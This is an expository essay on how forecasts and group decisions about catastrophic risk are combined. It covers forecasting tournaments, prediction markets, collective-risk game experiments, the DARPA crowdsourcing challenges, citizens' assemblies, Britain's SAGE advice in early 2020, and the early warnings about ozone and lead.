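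The short-run results did not show whose views on extinction to trust, though many people had hoped they would. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. With so few questions, luck affects the accuracy scores and could hide a modest relationship. The correlations were also low because people who disagreed about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years. More questions will resolve in 2030. For now, there is no good evidence that weighting forecasters by their short-run records improves a panel's estimate of extinction risk.

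### Percentages and odds

The way organisers ask a question can affect the estimates far more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 2 percent for extinction caused by AI and 5 percent for extinction from any cause. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers later asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of rare events and their odds, such as the chance of death by lightning. The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for AI, about 600,000 times lower, and to 1 in 15 million for any cause.

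Neither answer is clearly better. People who think in percentages may treat 1% or 2% as the lowest possible answer. But when the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest odds that remained, so the list also influenced their answers. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts, who have usually thought about the risks before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be large enough to change policy.

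Researchers can study this problem with rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. After Karger told her that about 1 in 300,000 die from lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. If such comparisons reliably improve estimates of risks like these, organisers would have some reason to use them for catastrophes. They would still have to choose the comparisons, and extinction has no close equivalent among the ways individuals die.

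### How a market price combines beliefs

Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading instead of a formula chosen by the organiser. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a disease reaches a certain country this year. A trader who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up. One who thinks the chance is 20 percent sells. The price settles where buying and selling balance.

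Under a common rule for staking money, each trader's order is proportional to their wealth multiplied by the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. If two traders with $100 each put an event's probability at 10 and 20 percent, and a third with $800 puts it at 50 percent, the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens is (100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.2 + 800 × 0.5)/1,000, or 43 cents. Traders who are often right gain money and therefore influence, so if the market runs long enough, the price gives more weight to traders with better track records.

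Prediction markets work best with frequent outcomes and many traders. In the market on epidemic disease rates that outperformed past trends, traders had private information from what they saw around them, and official figures settled the bets. In a thin market, a single wealthy trader can largely set the price, as in the example. Yang and Sandberg mention a theory that attempted manipulation can make a price more accurate, because it offers easy profits to traders who know better. But that requires informed traders with enough money to take the other side, and a thin market may have none.

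Bets on distant events also tie up money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe occurs by 2100 costs 3 cents, and a trader is sure that the catastrophe will not happen. To earn 3 cents by betting against it, she must set aside 97 cents until 2100. In a bank account paying 3 percent a year, the same 97 cents would grow to more than $8. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, she has no reason to correct the price.

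A contract that pays if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its owner, since either the event doesn't happen or nobody is left to collect. Even a trader certain of extinction would pay nothing for it, so its price would be near zero whatever people believed. A pessimist could instead borrow money now and promise to repay more if humanity survives. But for a 3 percent risk the fair extra repayment is only about 3 percent, and a lender's doubts about being repaid could easily outweigh that. Markets can price warning signs, such as a small nuclear exchange or an outbreak in a particular city, but people would have to judge separately how these could lead to extinction.

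### Forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to test forecasts of a global disaster. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four figures about the pandemic for the end of the year. The experts were more accurate, even compared with the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test, but they greatly underestimated the pandemic. Each person also gave a range for each figure that was supposed to have a 75% chance of containing the right answer. The experts' ranges should therefore have contained three of the four answers on average, but they contained 1.8.

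Organised crowds may have done better than experts and the public. According to Yang and Sandberg, the forecasting site Metaculus performed well against both. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling forecasts, because Metaculus users compete for reputation and update their forecasts as news arrives, whereas the British experts answered a survey once.

Pooled computer models provide stronger evidence. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups. Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that the combined forecast of deaths was the most consistently accurate between April 2020 and October 2021, while about a third of the individual models they evaluated did no better than a simple baseline. Errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. Pooling is therefore very useful to a hospital deciding how many beds it needs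 next week, but it helps much less with the question governments faced in January 2020, before anyone had a series of death counts to model.

### Machine forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too, answering thousands of questions at little cost. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to compare them with people on a standard set of questions. All the questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a system cannot have learned the answers in training. In the first published comparison, superforecasters were more accurate than the best AI model. The models tested dated from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the result does not show whether superforecasters or AI models are more accurate at the end of 2026.

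Karger and co-authors found that forecasters became more accurate with the help of an AI assistant. But if every member of a panel on catastrophic risk consulted the same assistant, they could all adopt its errors, which would lower the effective group size without anyone noticing. A ministry could reduce this risk by collecting its advisers' own estimates before they see the assistant's.

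## Experiments in which groups must pay to avert a shared loss

People may fail to act on a forecast even when it is accurate and everyone believes it. Suppose six villages know that a flood will probably ruin them unless they jointly pay for a dam. The dam would protect every village, including any that paid nothing, so each is tempted to let the other five pay. Learning more about the flood does not remove that temptation. Researchers study this problem with games in which the players know the odds and only have to decide who will pay.

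### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account and then saw what the others had given. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept the money they had not contributed. If the account fell short, they lost all the money they had kept, with a probability they had known from the start. A fair share was €2 a round, which left each player with €20.

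Ten groups played at each of three loss probabilities. Five groups reached the target when the loss was 90 percent likely, one when it was 50 percent likely, and none when it was 10 percent likely. Reaching the target could leave each player with a certain €20. If nobody contributed, each player could expect to keep €36 at a risk of 10 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. Paying for the target was therefore worse than gambling at the lowest risk and no better at the middle one. The five groups that fell short at 90 percent were the clearest failures, because only at that risk did reaching the target offer players more than they could expect from contributing nothing.

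*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out which outcomes of this game are stable, meaning that no player could expect to gain by changing only their own total contribution. A player who gives x keeps 40 − x if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing and lets the group fail can expect to keep 40(1 − p), where p is the probability of the loss. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if x is at most 40p. If no one gives more than that, six players raise at most 240p, which reaches the target of 120 only if p is at least one half.

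Everyone paying nothing is also stable at any risk below 100 percent, because one player cannot reach the target alone. At a 90 percent risk, a group can therefore settle into either success or failure, depending on what its members expect of one another. Members also have a reason to give less and hope that others make up the difference, since whoever gives least can expect to end up with the most.

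Huynh and colleagues also had five AI language models play the game. In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five gave about a fair share at every risk level above zero, and four gave money even when there was no risk. Testing only at high risk would have made their giving look like a sensible response to danger. In mixed groups, a single model that stopped paying in the last round could make the whole group fail.

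### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Unlike Milinski's players, who knew exactly how much they had to raise, governments rarely know how much prevention is enough or how bad the catastrophe would be. Barrett and Dannenberg tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately, with 400 students in groups of ten, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players first announced a proposed group total and a personal pledge, neither of them binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

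When the players knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups lost. Half of these groups were also unsure about the size of the loss. Sixteen of the 20 bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still had at least an 80 percent chance of losing. Everyone knew the odds, so these groups failed despite having accurate, shared beliefs.

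The reason is the price of the chips. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, or 135 in total. If the tenth player also buys 15, she spends €6: €1 on ten cheap chips and €5 on five expensive ones. If she buys none, she saves the €6 but loses €15, plus €0.75 in chip payments. She is therefore better off paying, even if the loss might be only €10.

If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range raises the chance of safety by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and costs €1. The same chip returns €2 to the group, so the ten players together would do best to buy all 200, but each does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others. The cheap chips are then not worth buying either, because if everyone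 buys only those, the total is 100, where the chance of safety is still zero, and a chip that costs €0.10 returns only €0.05.

By the same reasoning, an expensive chip is worth its price only if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is at least €1, so the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared groups facing ranges narrower and wider than this.

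| Possible thresholds | Width of the range | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Scientists who narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have made great progress, but this would not have saved any group. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues on similar grounds that climate tipping points are too uncertain to trigger action or serve as policy goals. Other uncertainties seem less harmful. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, adding a background risk to the game barely changed groups' contributions.

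### Warnings that arrive during the game

Uncertainty about the threshold may harm cooperation less when players can see one another pay. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90 percent of groups raised that much, compared with 30 percent when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. The 30 percent figure understates cooperation, because a group facing that range would have maximised its expected earnings by raising about $107, and groups raised $101 on average.

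Some groups learned halfway through that the range for the threshold had narrowed. A warning that put the threshold between $84 and $156 had little effect, and 40 percent of groups reached $120. After a warning that put it between $108 and $132, 70 percent reached $120. With ten groups in each condition, even the larger improvement could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the more precise warning raised $132, or $22 per person, which was enough to be certain of avoiding the loss.

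A warning can also show that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. When the threshold was certain, every group reached a target of 100 tokens, but only 64 percent reached a target of 150, which took three quarters of their money. Other groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 and learned halfway through that it was now between 145 and 155. They gave much more after the warning, but only 36 percent reached 150. Knowing the threshold therefore helps less when prevention is expensive or the warning comes late.

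Outside the laboratory, somebody also has to pay to find out the threshold. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models players who can buy this information. In the model, contributing is worthwhile only if the risk of loss, multiplied by the chance that the contribution is decisive, exceeds the share of her money that a player contributes. If the risk is 50 percent and the contribution costs a tenth of her money, she needs a better than 20 percent chance of being decisive. Once she learns the threshold, she may decide to contribute, but she may also find that contributing would be a waste.

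Cheap information made groups in the model more successful, and expensive information made them less successful. When members who bought information shared it with their group, cooperation emerged at lower levels of risk. False information did the most damage when it started with well-connected members, and cooperation nearly collapsed when it was spread in large campaigns.

### Larger groups, unequal groups and talk

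Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, varied group size in an experiment with 351 students in southern China. The target rose with group size so that each member's fair share stayed the same, and the risk of loss was 50 percent. Without communication, a little over half of the groups of three succeeded, compared with about a third of the groups of seven and a tenth of the groups of 11. In other groups, members could answer yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and see one another's answers. Among these, over 90 percent of the groups of three succeeded, as did about 60 percent of the groups of seven and about 20 percent of the groups of 11. Each condition had only eight groups of seven and eight of 11, but two repetitions, one with volunteers from 33 countries,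 gave similar results.

Larger groups failed more often even though the average contribution per person did not differ significantly with group size. This is likely because people tend to give slightly less than a fair share. A group of three will sometimes include enough generous members to reach the target, but in a group of 11, generous and stingy members are more likely to balance out, which leaves the total just short. Similarly, when each voter is usually wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong majority decision. In models of the game, larger groups also generally have more trouble reaching the threshold, according to *A collective risk dilemma for tourism restrictions under the COVID-19 context*. Some governments have responded by negotiating in small clubs before a full conference, a practice that Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) describe in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity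 and side deals in climate negotiations*. This makes agreement easier but leaves the club exposed to what countries outside it do.

Inequality adds a dispute about what each member owes. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used Milinski's payments and a 50 percent risk, but a computer made the first three rounds of contributions. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor entered round four with €28 and the rich with €40. If everyone then paid €2 a round, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14. If everyone stopped paying, the rich could expect €20 on average and the poor €14. The poor therefore gained nothing, on average, from an equal split of the remaining cost.

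Five of ten equal groups succeeded, compared with two of ten unequal ones. When players could announce non-binding pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal ones succeeded. With so few groups, the difference without pledges could easily be due to chance, and Milinski had seen only one success in ten at the same risk. The results within groups are more informative. In unequal groups that succeeded, the rich gave an average of €3.17 in round four, the first round in which they could choose, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor said the rich should pay more, but only 62 percent of the rich agreed.

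A much larger experiment supports the finding on inequality, although its players were trying to earn a reward rather than avoid a loss. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) describes games played by more than 1,600 people in groups of two and four. When groups had to reach a threshold, those with unequal incomes did worse, possibly because players disagreed about whether it was fair for everyone to give the same amount or the same proportion of their income. But when every contribution brought a proportional return, groups did best if the richer members were also the more productive ones.

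### The fish-school analogy

Yang and Sandberg hope that the right aggregation mechanism can turn members' conflicting aims into a strength, as in a school of fish. Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment allows a simple test of this, because averaging the players' proposals is one such mechanism. When the threshold was uncertain, the average proposal was 166 chips, below the ideal of 200. Pledges added up to about 158 chips, but the groups bought only 77. Most players had helped to set a fairly sensible target and then left others to meet it. When the threshold was known, proposals, pledges and purchases were all about 150, so combining opinions worked only when members had a reason to act on the result.

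A fish has such a reason, since turning with its neighbours keeps it safe and takes little effort. The analogy holds for people who want the same outcome and would lose by going their own way, such as health ministries choosing a shared format for reporting outbreaks. It also fits the game with a known threshold fairly well, once the players trust one another and agree on their shares. It fails when a member can enjoy the group's safety while leaving others to provide it. A school of fish would have the same problem if a few had to go hungry at its edge, watching for predators, while the rest fed in the middle.

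Differences between members helped in some of the experiments. In Wang, Hilbe and Zhang's experiment, productive rich players made their groups better off, and Wang, Jusup and colleagues found altruists who gave more and more as their group fell behind. But the altruists succeeded by paying for the free riders, who kept their money and did not change their aims. A government can rely on this only if the generous countries are also rich enough to cover for the others.

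### Agreements, penalties and shared pastures

Yang and Sandberg's defenders can reply that people, unlike fish, can change the rules they live under. Elinor Ostrom collected much of the evidence for this in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of communities that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half of each fine, which gave him an incentive to enforce the rule.

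Ostrom found that arrangements that lasted tended to share features, including clear limits on who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small. In laboratory games she ran with James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups that could talk managed a shared resource much better than groups that could not, and those that also chose their own system of fines did best.

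Communication in these games lets players learn what the others intend to do, which is different from making their estimates more accurate. Its value depends on whether players have a reason to keep their word. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players could make pledges in every condition, but only 18 percent kept them when the threshold was between 100 and 200. A fine of more than €0.80 for each missing expensive chip would have changed that by making it cheaper to contribute than to hold back, since each of these chips cost €1 and returned €0.20.

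Barrett and Dannenberg give two examples of treaties that changed incentives in this way. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships set technical standards for oil tankers, and adopting these standards became more worthwhile for each country as others did so. Neither method requires governments to know exactly where a dangerous threshold lies.

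Ostrom's evidence is harder to apply to a sudden global catastrophe. Villagers who put too many cows on a pasture can see the grass thinning and send fewer the next year. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments in which people took too much from a shared resource when they did not know the point at which it would collapse. States also have no official who can fine them without their consent. Other states can restrict trade with one that refuses to cooperate, but they lose some of that trade, and each would prefer the others to do it.

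## Public assemblies, emergency searches and crisis advice in practice

Observing real institutions can show that something is possible, how long it took and where it broke down. It gives much weaker evidence about causes, because a government goes through a particular crisis only once and there is rarely a comparison group, whereas an experimenter can run the same game with several groups. Successes also get more attention than failures. In *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues point out that famous examples of crowdsourcing, in which an organiser invites large numbers of people to work on a task, have overshadowed cases in which sabotage wrecked or badly hindered the work.

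### Ten red balloons

On 5 December 2009 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the continental United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. An intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from MIT found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes, with the help of almost 4,400 people it had recruited in about 36 hours. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes the winning team's method.

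The team promised $4,000 of the prize for each balloon and split it along the chain of invitations that led to the finder. Suppose Amy joins and invites Bill, Bill invites Carla, and Carla finds a balloon. Carla gets $2,000, Bill $1,000 and Amy $500, and the remaining $500 goes to charity. In a chain of n people, the person in position k receives

$4,000/2^(n − k + 1)

The payments add up to $4,000 × (1 − 1/2^n), so the team could never owe more than the prize.

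If the finder had received the whole $4,000, each new recruit would have been a competitor, giving Amy a reason to keep quiet. Under the MIT scheme, she could gain from inviting people without reducing what she would earn for finding a balloon herself. People abroad could also profit by recruiting Americans. The weakness is that a finder can invent recruiters. If Carla had signed up under one false name and then "invited" herself, she would have collected $3,000, and a second false name would have raised this to $3,500. Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anyone did so, perhaps because the contest was so short. In a later British contest, a man who found a target had his wife join his team and report it so that both were paid.

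It is unclear how much the scheme contributed to the victory. Counting everyone who joined, each member recruited an average of 0.8 others. The members formed 845 separate invitation trees, averaging about five people each. The scheme therefore multiplied the effect of publicity, but recruitment would have died out without more people joining on their own.

The other teams provide a rough comparison. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang et al., 2011) describes a Georgia Tech team that promised its winnings to charity, recruited about 1,400 people and found nine balloons. A team from five universities found six balloons, five of them by searching public posts and rival teams' websites. So most of the balloons could be found without paying anyone. Between 50 and 100 teams tried seriously, and whichever won would have had some unusual feature that looked like the reason it won.

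In *Bursting a Few Balloons Regarding the Famous DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, Madnick (2022) points out that a DARPA attendant stood beside each balloon and gave passers-by a certificate with its exact coordinates. MIT team members noticed that some finders had joined just before reporting a balloon, which suggests that they came across it by chance and then looked for a team that would pay them. Nobody interviewed the finders, so it is unknown how many did this. A missing child or a fugitive would have no attendant confirming their location, so the nine-hour record is weak evidence of how quickly a crowd could find one.

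The contest does show that a crowd's responses can need a lot of work afterwards. The MIT team received more than 200 reports, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. Averaging them would have been useless, since the midpoint between two balloons is the location of neither. Staff looked for inconsistencies instead. Faked reports of one location tended to use identical wording, whereas honest witnesses described the same place in slightly different ways. One report of a balloon in Florida came from a computer near Los Angeles. Fake photographs lacked the attendant and the DARPA banner, which the agency had not announced beforehand. All three teams that Tang and colleagues describe did this checking in a central operations room.

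### Searches for people, and sabotage

In March 2012 the US State Department sponsored a harder search, the Tag Challenge. Five actors playing thieves walked around Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington for 12 hours, and teams had to photograph them using only mug shots released that morning. The winning team, none of whose members lived in any of the five cities, found three. *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) estimates that as the deadline approached, about 46 percent of the relevant Twitter messages reached people in the target cities, compared with about 5 percent if people had passed them on without targeting anyone. People in a hurry can evidently still think about who is likely to help. But the winning team missed two of the five, which would not be good enough for a health agency looking for five infected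 travellers.

During the challenge, opponents impersonated the winning team online and ran a smear campaign against it. Sabotage did more damage in DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011, which offered $50,000 for reassembling five shredded documents. A team from the University of California, San Diego, let anyone move the pieces on a shared online board. It started two weeks late, solved the first three puzzles in about a day each and climbed to second place. Members of a rival team then began pulling apart the assembled pieces.

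Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues (2014), in *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving*, analysed every move on the board. The crowd handled honest mistakes well, repairing about 60 percent of them within a minute and a half in the third puzzle. It could not contain the attackers, although they seem to have been very few and the project had about 3,500 participants. *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge* attributes the sabotage to a single software engineer working over a couple of nights. The team could restore the lost work from backups, but activity on the board fell to about a tenth of its earlier level after the attacks, and the crowd never finished another puzzle. A crowd that can correct honest mistakes may therefore still be unable to defend itself against sabotage.

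Every other team in the contest, including the winner, worked in private. Naroditskiy and colleagues model the choice between open and closed work as a game between two firms competing for a prize. An open project is more productive than a closed one by a random amount between 0 and 1, but a rival can attack it. If an attack does less than 0.5 damage, both firms work in the open. If the damage d is greater, open work is stable only when an attack costs at least (2d − 1)/d² of the prize. That minimum is 56 percent of the prize when d is 0.6 and 94 percent when d is 0.8. The model suggests that an organiser should limit the harm any one contributor can do, for instance by requiring others to confirm each proposed move. The balloon search had this protection, because a false report wasted the staff's time but did not erase a true one.

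These cases were not unusual. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) list ten such challenges in their ten-year review, *Impossible by Conventional Means*, and report that many failed or only partly succeeded. Misinformation, sabotage, privacy concerns and political polarisation all hindered them. The reviewers still want more open challenges, because a contest can expose these weaknesses without doing much harm. That is a good reason to hold more, but the first contest gives an exaggerated idea of what a crowd can do in an emergency.

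### How the Global Assembly chose its members

Evaluators of citizens' assemblies mostly study who took part, how participants talked and what happened afterwards, because nobody can check an assembly's recommendations by going to look, as they can when a team reports a balloon.

The Global Assembly of 2021 was the first citizens' assembly with members from around the world. It asked how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organisers used an algorithm and NASA data on population density to pick 100 points on the map, with populous areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations recruited four to six people near each point. From this pool of 675, a second lottery chose one person per point, so that the 100 members roughly matched the world's population in sex, age, education and attitude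 to climate change. They came from 49 countries and met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks.

Selection for the Global Assembly was not fully random. In their evaluation report, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), Curato, Chalaye and colleagues explain that lockdowns, street crime and armed conflict often made it impossible to approach strangers. Some recruiters turned to friends or people they knew from language courses, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. A lottery weighted by population also tends to miss small places. A country with a thousandth of the world's people would get a seat in only about one draw in ten. Haiti and the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change, got no seats.

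### What evaluators of assemblies measure

Curato and colleagues interviewed members and staff, surveyed members, observed sessions and compared the opinions voiced in small groups with those found in wider public and academic debate. The comparison measures the range of views, not whether they were correct. The range was narrow. When they were recruited, 32 percent of members said climate change was not a global crisis, yet the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions. Some members may have objected only to the word "crisis", and many felt they had known too little to answer. Members also said little about adapting to climate change, and nobody made a thorough case against economic growth.

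The evaluators suspect that the expert committee was partly responsible. It had decided to concentrate on what could be done within five years, and its own discussions had similar gaps. Members watched recorded testimony, had few chances to question the experts, and often described the assembly as a classroom. In Dietrich and List's terms, the members shared one body of evidence, so adding more members could not have corrected its omissions. As in the field studies of teams, demographic diversity did not guarantee varied discussion.

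Members said that they had learned a great deal, and many changed their daily habits. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection from a March 2025 workshop, Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues report similar effects in online deliberations on Canadian foreign policy and, for Meta, on technology. Participants changed their opinions and gained trust in democratic processes. But a new opinion may be less accurate than the old one, and biased briefing material would change opinions too. A better test would be to have members forecast measurable outcomes, such as the number of homes a subsidy would insulate, and compare their forecasts with those of people from the same lottery who did not attend. The Global Assembly's evaluators had no such comparison.

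Evidence of members' satisfaction also has gaps. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly* reports a survey of the members and a poll of 1,917 Scottish adults. About two thirds of members answered the survey. If 90 percent of those who answered approved of the process, the share among all members could be anywhere from 60 to 93 percent, and unhappy members may have been less likely to reply. The public poll is valuable because an assembly can lend legitimacy to a policy only if people who did not attend have heard of the assembly and trust it.

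### What governments adopted

No government had commissioned the Global Assembly, so none was obliged to respond to it. The UN Secretary-General endorsed it, and its representatives spoke at five events inside the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow, but two of its organisers conceded that its effect on the conference was probably limited. The Global Assembly's *Press area* now links to a successor "for COP30 and beyond", COP30 being the UN climate conference held in Brazil in November 2025. The successor suggests that the organisers could raise support for a second attempt, but it does not show that the assembly changed what governments do.

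A government may not adopt an assembly's proposals even if it commissioned the assembly. In 2019 the French government convened 150 citizens to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 almost at once, and the climate law of 2021 weakened many others. In a final vote, the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

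The Paris city council went further in July 2024 by adopting a bill on homelessness drafted by its permanent citizens' assembly. In Barry and colleagues' collection, Claudia Chwalisz calls this the first time a major political body had directly passed legislation written by such an assembly. Chwalisz runs an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, so she has an interest in the bill's success, but the council's vote is on public record. Citizens, politicians and civil servants met three times and turned 43 ideas into 20 measures. These joint meetings may raise the adoption rate partly by removing whatever officials dislike. That could make proposals more workable, or the assembly could lose its independence, and the number of measures adopted does not show which has happened. The council's promised review of progress after a year is more useful because it would show whether the measures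 had been carried out.

### Britain's advisers in early 2020

Crisis advice usually comes from a small expert body. In early 2020 the British government relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired the group. SAGE gave ministers a consensus view. According to its minutes for 13 March, members agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak. Ten days later, with infections rising fast, the government ordered a lockdown.

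Two House of Commons committees examined these weeks in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021). They found that the gradual approach was a deliberate policy, which scientific advisers proposed and ministers accepted, and that it was wrong. They saw the agreement between advisers and ministers as a sign of "groupthink", the tendency of a close-knit group to protect its consensus instead of testing it. They also thought Britain had been too slow to learn from East Asian countries that were already containing the virus.

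Vallance told members of parliament in July 2020 that when SAGE saw in mid-March that infections were doubling about every three days, it advised ministers to introduce the remaining measures as soon as possible. SAGE's minutes of 13 March support part of this defence, since they record that the modellers' data were five to seven days old. At that doubling rate, data that old understate an epidemic by a factor of between three and five. In November 2023 Whitty conceded to the public inquiry into the pandemic that, with hindsight, the first lockdown had come a bit too late.

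Faster testing would have helped with stale data, and outside critics with groupthink. The inquiry also heard evidence that the advisers had not all thought alike. Vallance had called Whitty a "delayer" in his diary, while Whitty said that their differences were small and that he had been giving due weight to the harm a lockdown would do. If the advisers did disagree, part of the trouble may have been the form of their advice. A minister who reads a single agreed view cannot tell whether everyone shares it or whether it is a compromise. Listing each adviser's own estimate, as the better forecasting procedures do, would have taken almost no extra effort.

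The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, also criticised groupthink in her first report, in July 2024, saying it had affected the advice on preparing for a pandemic, which had concentrated on influenza. Her second report, in November 2025, cited modelling which estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate can't be checked by observation. Inquiries also tend to follow disasters and rarely examine close-knit committees whose consensus turned out to be right, so it is hard to say how often such agreement leads to error.

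### The warnings about ozone and lead

Yang and Sandberg give two examples of committed minorities who were right before most of their colleagues. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station had fallen steeply each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

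NASA satellites had recorded the same loss, but software had flagged the lowest readings as possible errors, and the scientists in charge were still checking them when the British paper appeared. Discounting extreme values, as a median does, is usually sensible, but it can delay the discovery of a real change that looks like a mistake. The British team had a long series of readings from one place and could check a strange value against its own instruments.

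While measuring the age of the Earth, Clair Patterson became expert at keeping stray lead out of his samples, and he realised that other laboratories' samples were contaminated. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on the subject, whose research the lead industry funded, held that such levels were normal and harmless. Patterson lost research contracts, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on airborne lead. He did join a later panel, whose 1980 report printed his dissent as a separate chapter. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

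A poll of specialists on lead in 1965 would probably have sided with Kehoe, and averaging Patterson's view with theirs would hardly have changed the result. Patterson's view survived because it did not have to win a vote. He could publish under his own name, and other scientists could repeat his measurements with cleaner methods. The same was true of the ozone researchers, whose theory predicted chemical changes that aircraft later found in the Antarctic air. Both groups persisted, but checkable evidence distinguished them from persistent minorities who are wrong. The 25 percent tipping point in Centola's naming game is different because no name was correct.

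It also helped that lead ruins catalytic converters, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol anyway, and that chemical companies were able to develop substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons. People remember these two warnings because they succeeded. Other minorities may have been right but lost their funding and given up, and nobody knows how many. Even here, the response took 13 years for ozone and about three decades for lead. A minority that warns of a fast-moving danger needs a quicker route, such as a right to put its dissent directly to ministers.

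### Speed, secrecy and central command

An epidemic that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week. The Global Assembly took 11 weeks, after months of preparation, and an epidemic growing at that rate would infect nearly everyone it could well before 11 weeks had passed. Assemblies are therefore of little use once an emergency has begun, but they could decide beforehand how much hardship a government may impose and on what evidence. This would fit the division of labour in the Odyssean Process. It would also save time during the crisis, because officials would not have to settle those moral questions then.

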